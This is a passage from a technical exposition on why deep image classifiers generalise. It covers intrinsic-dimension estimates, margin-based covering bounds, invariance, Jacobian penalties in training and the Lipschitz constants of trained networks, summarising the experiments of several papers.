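Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated $k$ from the distances between neighbouring images. In $k$ dimensions, the number of images within distance $r$ of a given image grows like $r^k$, so $k$ must be high if the tenth-nearest image is hardly farther away than the nearest.

The estimated dimension depends on how many neighbours are used. Going from 3 neighbours to 20 raised it from 7 to 13 for MNIST, from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet. All of these are far below the number of pixel values, which is about 150,000 for ImageNet. Since nobody knows the true dimension of photographs, Pope and colleagues checked the method on images from a generative network with only 10 free inputs, and the estimates were close to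 10.

They also used the generator to test whether $k$ affects learning. Networks trained to tell basenjis from beagles needed more training images as the number of free inputs rose from 16 to 128, while enlarging the images made almost no difference. These results support using $k$ instead of the number of pixels in the theory, but they don't support the exponential dependence on $k$. Even with two balls per direction, the number of cells would rise from 65,536 to $3.4\times10^{38}$, and no experiment could use training sets that grew in proportion.

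Later estimates disagree widely. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, compared five estimators on single classes and obtained 12 to 20 for two MNIST digits, 16 to 34 for two CIFAR-10 classes and 21 to 59 for two ImageNet classes. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), seven of eight methods estimated 8 to 15 for the digit 1, while the eighth gave 85. Huang and colleagues also cite diffusion-model estimates of 66 to 152 per digit. They note that distance-based methods tend to underestimate high dimensions, so Pope and colleagues may have underestimated $k$, which would make $K$ larger still.

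### Measured margins

Nobody can compute the exact input margin of a large network, but an attack gives an upper limit. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the network's classification. The paper tracked the average size of this change during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The average jumped after the first pass through the data and then fell, even late in training when error rates were already low. The average was about the same for test images as for training images.

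This makes the margin bound less convincing as an explanation. The theorem uses the smallest margin rather than the average, but if the smallest margin changed in the same way, the bound grew while the networks improved. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, kept the average margin much larger. But it also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, so here too the wider margin goes with higher test error.

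Training can widen margins. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018), a loss designed to do this raised the approximate average distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10 test images from about 70 to about 100. If all margins grew by the same factor, $K$ would shrink about 100-fold at $k = 13$ and 10,000-fold at $k = 26$. Adversarial training is a less reliable way to widen margins. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) found small average distances on CIFAR-10 for every kind of training it compared. For a network trained against attacks that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, the average distance was below that amount.

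These distances are for the worst direction, and the boundary can be much farther away in others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trained a network on 100-dimensional data in which a single direction separated the classes. The median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 across the other 99. Since cells may have any shape, making them long in the insensitive directions could reduce the number needed.

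For images, this probably doesn't reduce the number of training points much. On MNIST and ImageNet, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the large margins at high spatial frequencies (fine detail). Images vary little in those directions, so a ball-shaped cell is already long enough to cover the variation there.

### An estimate of K

To estimate $K$ we need the margin and the size of the data in the same units, so it is easier to work with proportions. Let $R$ be the median distance between two random images of a dataset. Assume that a ball of radius $r$ holds at most a share $\frac12(r/R)^k$ of the images, which is what $k$-dimensional growth up to distance $R$ would give. Balls of radius $\gamma/2$ then cover the data only if there are at least

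$$2\left(\frac{2R}{\gamma}\right)^{k}$$

of them. $K$ is at least this large, even without the extra factor for the labels.

The smallest margin is at most $R/2$, whatever the network. Half of all pairs of images are less than $R$ apart, and with ten or more equally common classes, at least nine pairs in ten have different labels. Many pairs therefore have different labels and are less than $R$ apart, and the two images in such a pair can't both have margins greater than half the distance between them. The table gives the number of cells at $\gamma = R/2$ and $\gamma = R/5$, using the dimensions from Pope and colleagues.

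| Dataset | Training images | $k$ | Cells if $\gamma = R/2$ | Cells if $\gamma = R/5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 7 to 13 | 33,000 to $1.3\times10^8$ | $2\times10^7$ to $2\times10^{13}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 13 to 26 | $1.3\times10^8$ to $9\times10^{15}$ | $2\times10^{13}$ to $2\times10^{26}$ |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 26 to 43 | $9\times10^{15}$ to $1.5\times10^{26}$ | $2\times10^{26}$ to $2\times10^{43}$ |

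The bound is below 1 in only one of these cases, MNIST with the lowest dimension and the largest conceivable margin, where it is 0.87. For MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1, $R$ is about 10, so $\gamma = R/5$ means that no change of length 2 or less alters the network's classification of any training image. That is already a generous assumption for an ordinary network's smallest margin.

The estimate is rough because the balls are mostly smaller than the distance between neighbouring images, and nobody can observe how the data fill space at that scale. If the data had a lower dimension at that scale, fewer cells would be needed. But the entries for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet exceed the number of training images by factors ranging from thousands to $10^{37}$, so the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

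Measuring distances along the data manifold still leaves a ceiling on the margin, because the halfway point on the shortest path between two images with different labels can't have both labels either. If the classes form separate pieces with no path between them, the margin along the data could be unlimited, and $K$ could be as small as the number of pieces. But an unlimited margin means that the network is right everywhere on each piece that contains a training image, which is most of what we wanted to prove.

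### Errors only in empty cells

Xu and Mannor's theorem holds for any training error, but we can prove a tighter bound for a network that makes no training errors. The cells in the margin argument each have a single label and a diameter of at most $\gamma$. If every training point has a margin above $\gamma$, the network can err only in cells that contain no training point.

A cell with probability $p$ contains none of the $n$ training points with probability $(1-p)^n \le e^{-np}$. On average, it therefore contributes at most $p\,e^{-np}$ to the error rate. This is largest when $p = 1/n$, where it equals $1/(en)$. Adding up the $K$ cells gives

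$$\text{expected error} \le \frac{K}{e\,n},$$

averaged over training sets, provided that training always reaches these margins. In the worked case this is 0.063 instead of 0.49.

A version that holds with high probability follows from the same union over sets of cells as before. A set of cells with total probability $t$ contains no training point with probability at most $e^{-nt}$, and there are $2^K$ such sets. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the empty cells have a total probability of at most

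$$\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ this is 0.118 in the worked example. Both limits scale as $K/n$ instead of $\sqrt{K/n}$, because we no longer have to estimate how often the network errs in the occupied cells.

The number of cells $K$ still has to be of the order of $n$ or smaller. If all cells are equally likely and there are as many cells as training points, 37% of new examples fall in empty cells, where the margin implies nothing about what the network does. With ten times as many cells, the figure is 90%, and in the worked case with the doubled Lipschitz constant it is 99.4%.

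Dividing the space into cells loses part of the guarantee. A new example may lie within $\gamma$ of a training point in a neighbouring cell, and the network also classifies it correctly if the labels match. A ball of radius $\gamma$ around a training point has $2^k$ times the volume of a ball-shaped cell, so the loss can be large. Under the assumptions of the table, with $k = 13$ and $\gamma = R/2$, an MNIST image has 3.7 training images within $\gamma$ on average. About 2.6% of new images would have none, yet the partition bound for the same case is vacuous. But at $\gamma = R/5$, practically every new image is too far from all the training images for the guarantee to apply.

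### A nearest-neighbour classifier has the same guarantee

The argument used the network only within distance $\gamma$ of the training points, where a much simpler classifier, one-nearest-neighbour, makes the same predictions. If an input $x$ lies within $\gamma$ of some training point, its nearest training point $x_j$ is also within $\gamma$. Since $x_j$ has a margin above $\gamma$, the network gives $x$ the label of $x_j$. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier does the same by definition.

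So the nearest-neighbour classifier also has a margin of at least $\gamma$ at every training point, and every bound in this section applies to it with the same $K$. In fact its bounds are at least as good as the network's. If the closest two training points with different labels are $t$ apart, the smallest margin of the nearest-neighbour classifier is $t/2$, and no classifier without training errors can have a larger one. (Xu and Mannor's open question about nearest neighbours concerns data without such a gap between the classes. With one, a fixed partition works.)

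A small Lipschitz constant isn't specific to networks either. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) credits von Luxburg and Bousquet with observing that nearest-neighbour classification with labels $\pm1$ is essentially a Lipschitz extension. A Lipschitz function extends the labels from the training points to the whole space, and its sign gives the predicted label. The best such function has the smallest Lipschitz constant of any that fits the labels, $2/t$, where $t$ is the smallest distance between training points with opposite labels. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) builds a practical classifier this way, using an approximate nearest-neighbour search.

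This gives a test that needs no estimate of $k$ or $K$. The share of new examples for which the margin guarantees a correct answer can't exceed the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier. On raw pixels, that classifier gets roughly 97% of MNIST test digits right but well under half of CIFAR-10 test images, while Pope and colleagues list a network with 99.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. So no argument that uses only the margins at the training points, in pixel distance, can guarantee even 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for any network. Most of the accuracy we want to explain comes from images farther than $\gamma$ from every training image of their class.

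*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) compares how many training points two learners need. The two classes lie on parallel flat $k$-dimensional sheets at distance 2, so the largest possible margin is 1. The first learner is sure to be right only within distance 1 of its training points, so it needs a training point within 1 of every place on the sheets. The second, the nearest-neighbour classifier, needs one only within 2, because the other sheet is that far away. Since its radius is half as large, the first learner needs about $2^k$ times as many points. The paper proves that the factor is still at least $2^{k/2}$ if both learners must also withstand attacks of size up to 1.

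They take this as an argument against relying on adversarial training, but it applies to the margin bound as well. A network's guarantee doesn't cover the space between the balls, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule classifies points there sensibly. Real networks evidently do so too, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

Generalisation theorems for nearest neighbours have the same problem with dimension. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) bounds the expected error by twice the best possible error plus $4L/n^{1/(k+1)}$, where $L$ now limits how fast the label probabilities change with the input. With $L = 1$, $k = 10$ and 60,000 points, the second term is 1.47.

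One defence of the margin bound is that a network's resemblance to a nearest-neighbour classifier may be a good sign, if we measure distance in the right space. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, compared trained networks with nearest-neighbour classifiers at various layers. The two behaved alike only when the network did not overfit, and they conclude that similar behaviour on new data is a sign of generalisation. A late layer may group images by class so well that a few cells are enough to partition its outputs. But the explanation then depends on how training produced such a layer, which the margin theorem doesn't address. The layer also depends on the training data, so the partition must either come from other data or be fixed in the input space.

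### Invariance as a way to reduce K

A better answer to the problem of large $K$ is that a network doesn't need separate training points for images it treats as identical. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues developed this idea in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (2016) for a classifier that gives the same output for an image and each of its $T$ transformed versions, such as rotated copies. They describe the input space as a smaller base space together with all its transformed copies.

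If the network is invariant, a cell can consist of a small ball in the base space and all $T$ copies of that ball. Two inputs in such a cell have the same outputs as two nearby points of the base space, so the margin argument still works. $K$ is then the number of classes times the covering number of the base space alone (their Theorem 2).

How much smaller this is depends on the transformations. Theorem 3 gives two conditions under which the covering number falls by at least a factor of $T$, and the margin bound therefore by at least $\sqrt T$:

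- Any two points of the base space, after two different transformations, are more than $\gamma$ apart.
- No transformation brings two points of the base space closer together.

Under the first condition, no ball of radius $\gamma/2$ can contain points from two copies of the base space, so each copy needs its own balls. Under the second, each copy needs at least as many balls as the base space. If a transformation moves images by less than $\gamma$, the first condition fails. One ball may then contain both versions of an image, so the gain from invariance is smaller.

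Their illustration uses four shapes in 16-by-16 images. There are 256 cyclic shifts, and both conditions hold for balls of radius below 0.375, so invariance to shifts cuts the bound by a factor of 16. Adding 90-degree rotations for two of the shapes raises $T$ to 1,024 and the factor to 32. The other two shapes, a circle and a cross, look the same after such a rotation, so for them invariance to rotation doesn't reduce the covering number or the bound.

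(The paper defines the score in the same way as the 2017 preprint and so makes the same mistake by a factor of 2 in the margin. The comparison between invariant and ordinary classifiers holds at any radius and is not affected.)

For MNIST with $k = 13$ and the largest possible margin, reducing the $1.3\times10^8$ cells to the 43,000 that 60,000 images can support would take about 3,100 transformations. Sokolić and colleagues expect their results to extend to continuous transformations. Each of these removes one direction from the data, which divides the estimate of $K$ by $2R/\gamma$. This factor is 4 at the largest margin, so removing six directions would be enough. Shifts along two axes, scaling along two axes, rotation and shear make six. A margin of $\gamma = R/5$ would require removing nine of the thirteen directions, and there are few obvious candidates for the other three.

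The first experiment compared an ordinary seven-layer network with an invariant one, which processes rotated copies of each image and averages the results. The data were MNIST digits in 2, 4 or 8 random orientations. The invariant network had a much smaller gap between training and test accuracy, especially with few training images. Its gap was also about the same for all three datasets, whereas the ordinary network's gap grew with the number of orientations.

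The ratio of the two gaps roughly followed the predicted $\sqrt T$, which is 1.4, 2 and 2.8 for $T = 2$, 4 and 8. The ordinary network was worse than predicted with few images and better with many, perhaps because it had learned some of the invariance from the data. When each image was replaced by the average of its rotated copies, the two networks performed the same, as the theory predicts. The $\sqrt T$ prediction is one of the few quantities from the covering argument that came close to a measured ratio. However, it is a ratio of two bounds, so the exponential factor that makes each bound so large cancels.

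The second experiment, on CIFAR-10, fits the theory less well. Sokolić and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the network's last pooled features for an image and for a shifted or mirrored copy. Test accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.1% with 5,000 training images and from 93.65% to 94.5% with 50,000. The generalisation gap was smaller by a factor of 1.5 to 2 than for a network trained without transformed copies. The theorem would allow a factor of 12.7 for the $T = 162$ transformations, which are 81 shifts, each with or without a reflection.

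They point out that the baseline network is already partly invariant to shifts and that the penalty makes the other network only approximately invariant. Another likely reason is that shifting a photograph by one pixel barely changes it, so the first condition fails.

*Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (2021) estimates how much different transformations reduce the covering number of actual samples. Of those compared, cropping gave the smallest covering number on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On 800 images from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional models, changing the viewpoint gave clearly the smallest. The theory therefore predicts the largest benefit from invariance to cropping on CIFAR-10 and to viewpoint on ShapeNet.

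The nearest-neighbour comparison still applies to invariant networks, because a nearest-neighbour classifier that undoes the transformations and compares images in the base space has the same guarantee as the network. But convolutional networks have some invariance to shifts by design, while a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels has none. Invariance can therefore explain part of the difference between these two on CIFAR-10, which the margin alone cannot.

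## Penalising the Jacobian during training

By the margin theorem, a training point has a wide margin if its score gap is large and the Jacobian is small around it. Ordinary training already widens the gaps, so Sokolić and colleagues add a penalty on the Jacobian and minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f,z_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|J(x_i)\|_F^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

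The theorem uses the spectral norm, but its gradient requires a singular value decomposition of every example's Jacobian at every training step, which is slow. The Frobenius norm avoids this, and for a Jacobian of rank $r$

$$\|J\|_2^2 \le \|J\|_F^2 \le r\,\|J\|_2^2.$$

A small Frobenius norm therefore guarantees a small spectral norm. Since $r$ is at most the number of classes $c$, the penalty is at most 10 times the squared spectral norm on MNIST, but possibly 1,000 times on ImageNet.

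Both norms include output changes that don't affect the classification. In the earlier linear network with outputs $x_1+10x_2$ and $-x_1+10x_2$, for example, the penalty would mostly reduce sensitivity to $x_2$, which is harmless because $x_2$ changes both outputs equally. Adding a softmax removes this problem, because adding the same number to all outputs doesn't change the probabilities, but it creates another problem, described below.

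### One backward pass per class

Row $k$ of the Jacobian is the gradient of output $k$ with respect to the input, and one backward pass computes it. The penalty is the sum of the squared lengths of the $c$ rows. Training then requires differentiating this sum with respect to the weights.

For layer $l$ with weight matrix $W_l$, row $k$ is $a_k W_l B$. Here $B$ is the Jacobian of the layers before $l$, and $a_k$ is the gradient of output $k$ with respect to the weighted sums in layer $l$. If $a_k$ stays fixed, the derivative of the row's squared length is

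$$2\,a_k^\top a_k\, W_l\, B B^\top.$$

The preprint omits the final $B^\top$, so its formula gives a matrix of the wrong shape for every layer after the first. This error may not have affected the experiments, which ran in Theano, a library with automatic differentiation. In a ReLU network with linear outputs, $a_k$ stays fixed under almost all small weight changes, because the activation slopes are 0 or 1. With a softmax output, $a_k$ varies, so the derivative has another term.

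On MNIST, which has ten classes, the penalty raised the training time per batch from 0.003 to 0.030 seconds, a factor of 10. If this factor grows in proportion to the number of classes, training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 1,000 times as long with the penalty as without it.

Sokolić and colleagues therefore use a version that needs less computation for large networks. For each training example they pick one output at random, and at each layer they penalise the squared gradient of that output with respect to the layer's input. They treat this input as fixed, so $B$ drops out and the derivative becomes $2a^\top a W_l$. One extra backward pass is enough for all layers, and training on ImageNet took only 1.58 times as long.

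Choosing one output at random only divides the penalty by $c$ on average. Dropping $B$ changes the penalty more fundamentally, because the layer's response to every direction of its input now counts equally, including directions that the earlier layers never produce.

### Gains in test accuracy

The first comparison used a network with two convolutional layers, and the baseline was weight decay, the usual penalty on the size of the weights. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a batch-normalised network with nine convolutional layers and a residual network with 22 layers. The baseline for each was the same network without the Jacobian penalty. The residual network used the per-layer version of the penalty.

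| Network and data | Training images | Baseline test accuracy | With Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1,000 | 94.00% | 96.03% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 50,000 | 99.10% | 99.35% |
| Batch-normalised, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 60.86% | 66.15% |
| Batch-normalised, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 87.44% | 88.95% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 55.69% | 62.79% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10, augmented | 50,000 | 93.34% | 94.32% |

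The penalty helped in every row, and the share of errors it removed hardly depended on the amount of data. On MNIST it removed 34% of the errors with 1,000 images and 28% with 50,000. For the batch-normalised network the figures are 14% and 12%. Sokolić and colleagues stress that the penalty helps most when data are scarce, which is true in percentage points.

They also trained fully connected networks with two to four layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and chose the strength of each penalty on validation data. The Jacobian penalty beat weight decay every time. On MNIST, the four-layer network did as well with 20,000 images and the Jacobian penalty as with 50,000 images and weight decay.

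A third dataset contained depth images of 81 hand gestures. With 50,000 training images, accuracy rose from 97.18% to 97.54% on new images of the same people and from 45.12% to 46.78% on images of people not in the training set. The theorem assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover the second result.

These gains don't make the bound informative. Under the earlier estimate of $K$, no penalty can bring the bound on the gap below 6.8 for MNIST with 1,000 images or 60 for CIFAR-10 with 50,000, because these values already assume the largest possible margin.

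### A smaller gap on ImageNet

In the ImageNet experiment, Sokolić and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. They trained it with and without data augmentation (random crops and colour changes).

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.82% | 28.29% | 61.53 |
| Jacobian penalty | 59.52% | 35.69% | 23.83 |
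| Augmentation | 59.89% | 46.75% | 13.14 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 59.54% | 47.51% | 12.03 |

Without augmentation, the penalty reduced the gap between training and test accuracy by 37.7 points, but 30.3 of these came from lower training accuracy and only 7.4 from higher test accuracy. The gap alone is a poor measure of success, because a classifier that always gives the same answer has a gap of about zero.

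Augmentation lowered training accuracy to almost the same level as the penalty did, but gave test accuracy 11 points higher. So the penalty is a much weaker substitute for knowing which changes to an image don't change its label. Adding the penalty to augmentation gained 0.76 points, but the paper reports no spread over repeated runs, so it's hard to tell how reliable that difference is.

The theory also gives little information about the penalised network, because the margin bound requires a positive score gap at every training image and this network misclassified 40% of them.

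### Flat at the training points, steep beside them

The theorem requires a small Jacobian everywhere within the margin of a training point, but the penalty acts only at the point itself. Suppose a network with one input has two outputs, $1 - 100\max(x-0.01,\,0)$ and 0. At a training point $x = 0$, the score gap is 1 and the Jacobian and the penalty are both zero, even though the outputs tie at $x = 0.02$.

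Gradient descent on the penalty wouldn't repair this network. The slope at $x = 0$ stays zero if the kink moves slightly, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the kink's position is zero. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives more generally that in ReLU networks, a penalty on the gradient of an output sends no gradient to the biases, the constants added to the weighted sums. The biases help determine where the kinks are. Smooth activations and a softmax on top both weaken this conclusion.

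Penalising the Jacobian on average over all inputs wouldn't be enough either. Suppose inputs are spread uniformly over a ten-dimensional unit cube, and there are 50,000 training points with labels $\pm1$. Suppose also that a function equals the label within 0.05 of each training point, falls linearly to zero at distance 0.1, and is zero elsewhere. It fits every training point, and its Jacobian penalty at those points is zero. Its average squared gradient over the whole cube is at most about 0.005, because the steep shells have so little volume. But the function is nonzero on only about 0.001% of the cube.

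*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) raises the same objection to using the average squared gradient as a measure of complexity, and proposes penalising it over regions around the training points. This penalty is closer to the theorem, which depends on the steepest slope in the region.

If the Jacobian includes the softmax, as it does in the theorem, a network can lower the penalty by scaling up its last weight matrix, because the softmax is almost flat where the network is confident. This scaling doesn't move the decision boundary. If the Jacobian leaves out the softmax, scaling the same matrix down lowers the penalty, and the margin again stays the same. In both cases the margin depends on the Jacobian relative to the gap between the class scores, while the penalty contains only the Jacobian.

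### Random directions make the penalty cheap

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trace such penalties back to Drucker and LeCun, who in the early 1990s penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They apply the penalty to the outputs before the softmax and solve the problem of cost with a random unit vector $v$ in the space of outputs:

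$$\|J\|_F^2 = c\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J\|^2.$$

The identity holds because each squared coordinate of $v$ averages $1/c$ and the products of different coordinates average zero. Computing $v^\top J$ takes one backward pass, however many classes there are. (One of the paper's formulas omits the factor $c$, but its algorithm includes it.)

A single random vector gives a noisy estimate. Hoffman and colleagues show that its variance is at most $2(c-1)/(c+2)$ times the squared mean, where $c$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the typical error can be up to 122% on one image, but only about 12% on the average over a batch of 100. On MNIST, training with one random vector gave almost the same accuracy as the exact penalty and took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The largest increase in training time they saw was a factor of about 2.

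They criticise penalties on the Jacobian of each separate layer for restricting the network more than necessary, and they include the faster version of Sokolić and colleagues' penalty in this criticism. That version is a little different, since it penalises the gradient of the final output with respect to each layer's input. The criticism still applies, because using a random output would have been enough to make the full penalty quick to compute, without dropping $B$.

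The accuracy results were much less encouraging than in the earlier experiments. On the full MNIST training set, the Jacobian norm on test images fell from 32.9 to 1.1, but accuracy only went from 98.9% to 99.0%, a difference within the error bars. The table gives the results for a convolutional network on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

| Training | Test accuracy | Jacobian norm on test images |
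|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 76.8% | 115 |
| Weight decay | 77.8% | 29 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | 184 |
| Jacobian penalty | 75.4% | 4 |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the best accuracy and the largest Jacobian. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the size of the Jacobian determines how well a network generalises. However, Hoffman and colleagues reused the penalty strength they had chosen on MNIST, which may have put the penalty at a disadvantage. With only 30 images per class, the penalty did raise accuracy, from 26.6% to 30.0%.

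The penalty most clearly improved resistance to altered images, including adversarial ones. They report that it can typically double the distance an attack has to move an image without much loss of accuracy. This gain is modest compared with the 29-fold fall in the Jacobian norm, probably in part because the penalty also shrinks the score gaps.

### Penalties in 2026

In *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) ran a much larger comparison of penalties, training 960 small fully connected networks across eight datasets, four activation functions, six ways of regularising and five random seeds. The method penalises each layer's own Jacobian. For unit $i$ with activation slope $\phi_i'$ and weights $w_i$, it adds $(\phi_i')^2\|w_i\|^2$, and the sum over a layer's units is exactly the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's Jacobian. This needs no extra backward pass.

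Average test accuracy was 76.70% with the layer-wise penalty and 76.27% with no regularisation. A penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, of the kind Drucker and LeCun proposed, gave 76.36%. A likely reason for the small gain is that this gradient is already close to zero wherever the network classifies correctly with high confidence. The layer-wise penalty was significantly better than no regularisation, weight decay and the input-gradient penalty, but not significantly better than dropout or spectral normalisation, which limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix.

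Martnishn concludes that the penalty matters most when data are scarce. Its largest advantage over the average of the other methods was 1.29 points, on 3,500 MNIST images with 40% corrupted labels. But on a text dataset with 5,600 examples it did 0.02 points worse than the average, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation.

Jacobian penalties are now also used in image generation. *ROAD* (2026) estimates the penalty from random directions while training a fast image generator against a network that evaluates images. The amount of computation depends on the number of random directions, not the number of outputs. The squaring must come before the average over directions. Averaging first would let independent random directions partly cancel, dividing the expected penalty by the number of directions.

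*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) studied networks that generate images by removing noise. Too strong a penalty on random directions produced worse images than no penalty. The best images came from combining this penalty with a term that strengthens the directions useful for reconstructing the image. A smaller Jacobian is therefore not better in every direction, but the Frobenius norm treats all directions alike.

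### How training limits the Jacobian by itself

Networks generalise without any Jacobian penalty, so it matters whether ordinary training keeps the Jacobian small. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derive such an effect from the fact that the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W_1$. For a network with one output, let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to the product $W_1x$. The gradient with respect to the input is $W_1^\top g$, and the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is $g x^\top$, whose length is $\|g\|\,\|x\|$. Therefore

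$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\;\|\nabla_{W_1} f(x)\|.$$

If training limits the gradient with respect to the weights, it also limits the gradient with respect to the input.

Training does limit the weight gradient, because large steps are unstable on a sharply curved loss. Near a solution, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies a small deviation in a direction of curvature $h$ by $1-\eta h$. The deviation grows if $h > 2/\eta$, so gradient descent can't settle there. For squared loss and a network that fits every training point, the curvatures add up to the mean squared gradient of $f$ with respect to the weights. With $w$ weights in total, this mean is at most $2w/\eta$, and so

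$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\cdot\frac{2w}{\eta}.$$

The bound is too large to be a useful guarantee. With a million weights, $\eta = 0.1$, $\|W_1\| = 2.27$ and inputs of length 10, the typical input gradient could still be about 1,000. The formula's prediction that larger learning rates lead to flatter functions is more interesting. For stochastic gradient descent, Ma and Ying also bound higher powers of the gradients, and those bounds also tighten as the batch gets smaller.

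Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and batch sizes. The gradients with respect to weights and inputs were strongly correlated across solutions, and both were small when the learning rate was large and the batch size was small.

The argument depends on $\|W_1\|$ staying moderate. In a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$, for example, the gradient with respect to the weights is $x$ for every $w$, and the first inequality reduces to $\|w\|\le\|w\|$, so the stability of training puts no limit on the slope. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, $\|W_1\|$ rose from 1.03 to 2.27 and then levelled off, so the assumption was reasonable there.

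Unlike the penalty, this theory extends beyond the training points. Replacing a training input $x_i$ with a nearby $x$ changes $W_1x_i$ to $W_1x$, and a small change in $W_1$ with the input held at $x_i$ would produce the same change. So if the weight gradient stays moderate when the weights move slightly, the input gradient stays moderate in a ball around $x_i$. The argument relies on an assumption about nearby weights instead of one about nearby inputs, and nobody has proved that this assumption holds for trained networks in general.

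The resulting bound on the expected squared error grows with $n^{1/q}\delta^2$, where $q$ is the order of the stability condition and almost every new input lies within distance $\delta$ of a training point. For data of intrinsic dimension $k$, $\delta$ shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/k}$. The bound therefore falls no faster than $n^{-2/k}$, even for very large $q$. At $k = 26$, halving the bound takes at least $2^{13}$, or about 8,000, times as much data.

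Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They define a network's geometric complexity as the mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the training points, before the softmax. This is the same quantity that Hoffman and colleagues penalise. Since gradient descent takes steps of finite size $\eta$, it follows the slope of a slightly different loss more closely than that of the original:

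$$\text{loss} + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The extra term favours small weight gradients, and an inequality with one term per layer transfers this pressure to the input gradients. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the argument, suggests that the pressure may therefore increase with depth. This would fit the earlier finding that the largest Jacobian norm on the training images fell as networks became deeper, although a flat softmax could also explain that.

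The transfer holds only if the layer terms do not shrink faster than the weight gradients during training and the gradients of different examples do not cancel. The regularising effect also weakens as the network fits the data, because the extra term weights each gradient by the squared error of the prediction.

To test the prediction, Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum or augmentation. All models reached zero training loss. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Weight decay and spectral penalties also lowered the complexity, though neither targets it directly. Networks start close to the zero function, so their complexity is low before training. The experiments don't establish that low complexity caused the better accuracy, since changing the learning rate changes many things at once. Dherin and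 colleagues also point out that a network can have low complexity at the training data but a large Lipschitz constant elsewhere.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists as an open problem whether deep networks minimise some precise measure of complexity among the functions that fit the data. In general, stability under gradient descent isn't enough to explain why networks generalise. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proves that the generalisation error of stable solutions goes to zero, but in the worst case no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ for $n$ training examples and $d$ input coordinates. Halving that bound takes 45 times as much data at $d = 10$ and about $1.6\times10^{15}$ times as much at $d = 100$. The bound doesn't apply to networks with small weights, so small weights can give a much stronger guarantee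 than stability does.

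## Lipschitz constants of trained networks

The margin bound depends on the network only through $L/s$, where $L$ bounds the norm of the Jacobian near the training points and $s$ is the smallest score gap. If the bound explains generalisation, $L/s$ should be smaller for networks that generalise better, and it shouldn't grow quickly with the size of the training set. Researchers have measured $L$ or a similar quantity for thousands of trained networks. Nobody can compute $L$ exactly for a large network, so the results depend heavily on how it was estimated.

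### Limits from above and below

A ReLU network is linear on each region of input space where the same hidden units are on, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the Jacobians of those regions. A network with 300 hidden units has up to $2^{300}$ (about $2\times10^{90}$) possible on/off patterns. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

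The largest Jacobian norm over many inputs is an easily computed lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues use gradient ascent to search for inputs with larger norms instead of relying on the data. Both methods may miss the input where the norm is largest, so a lower bound cannot certify a margin.

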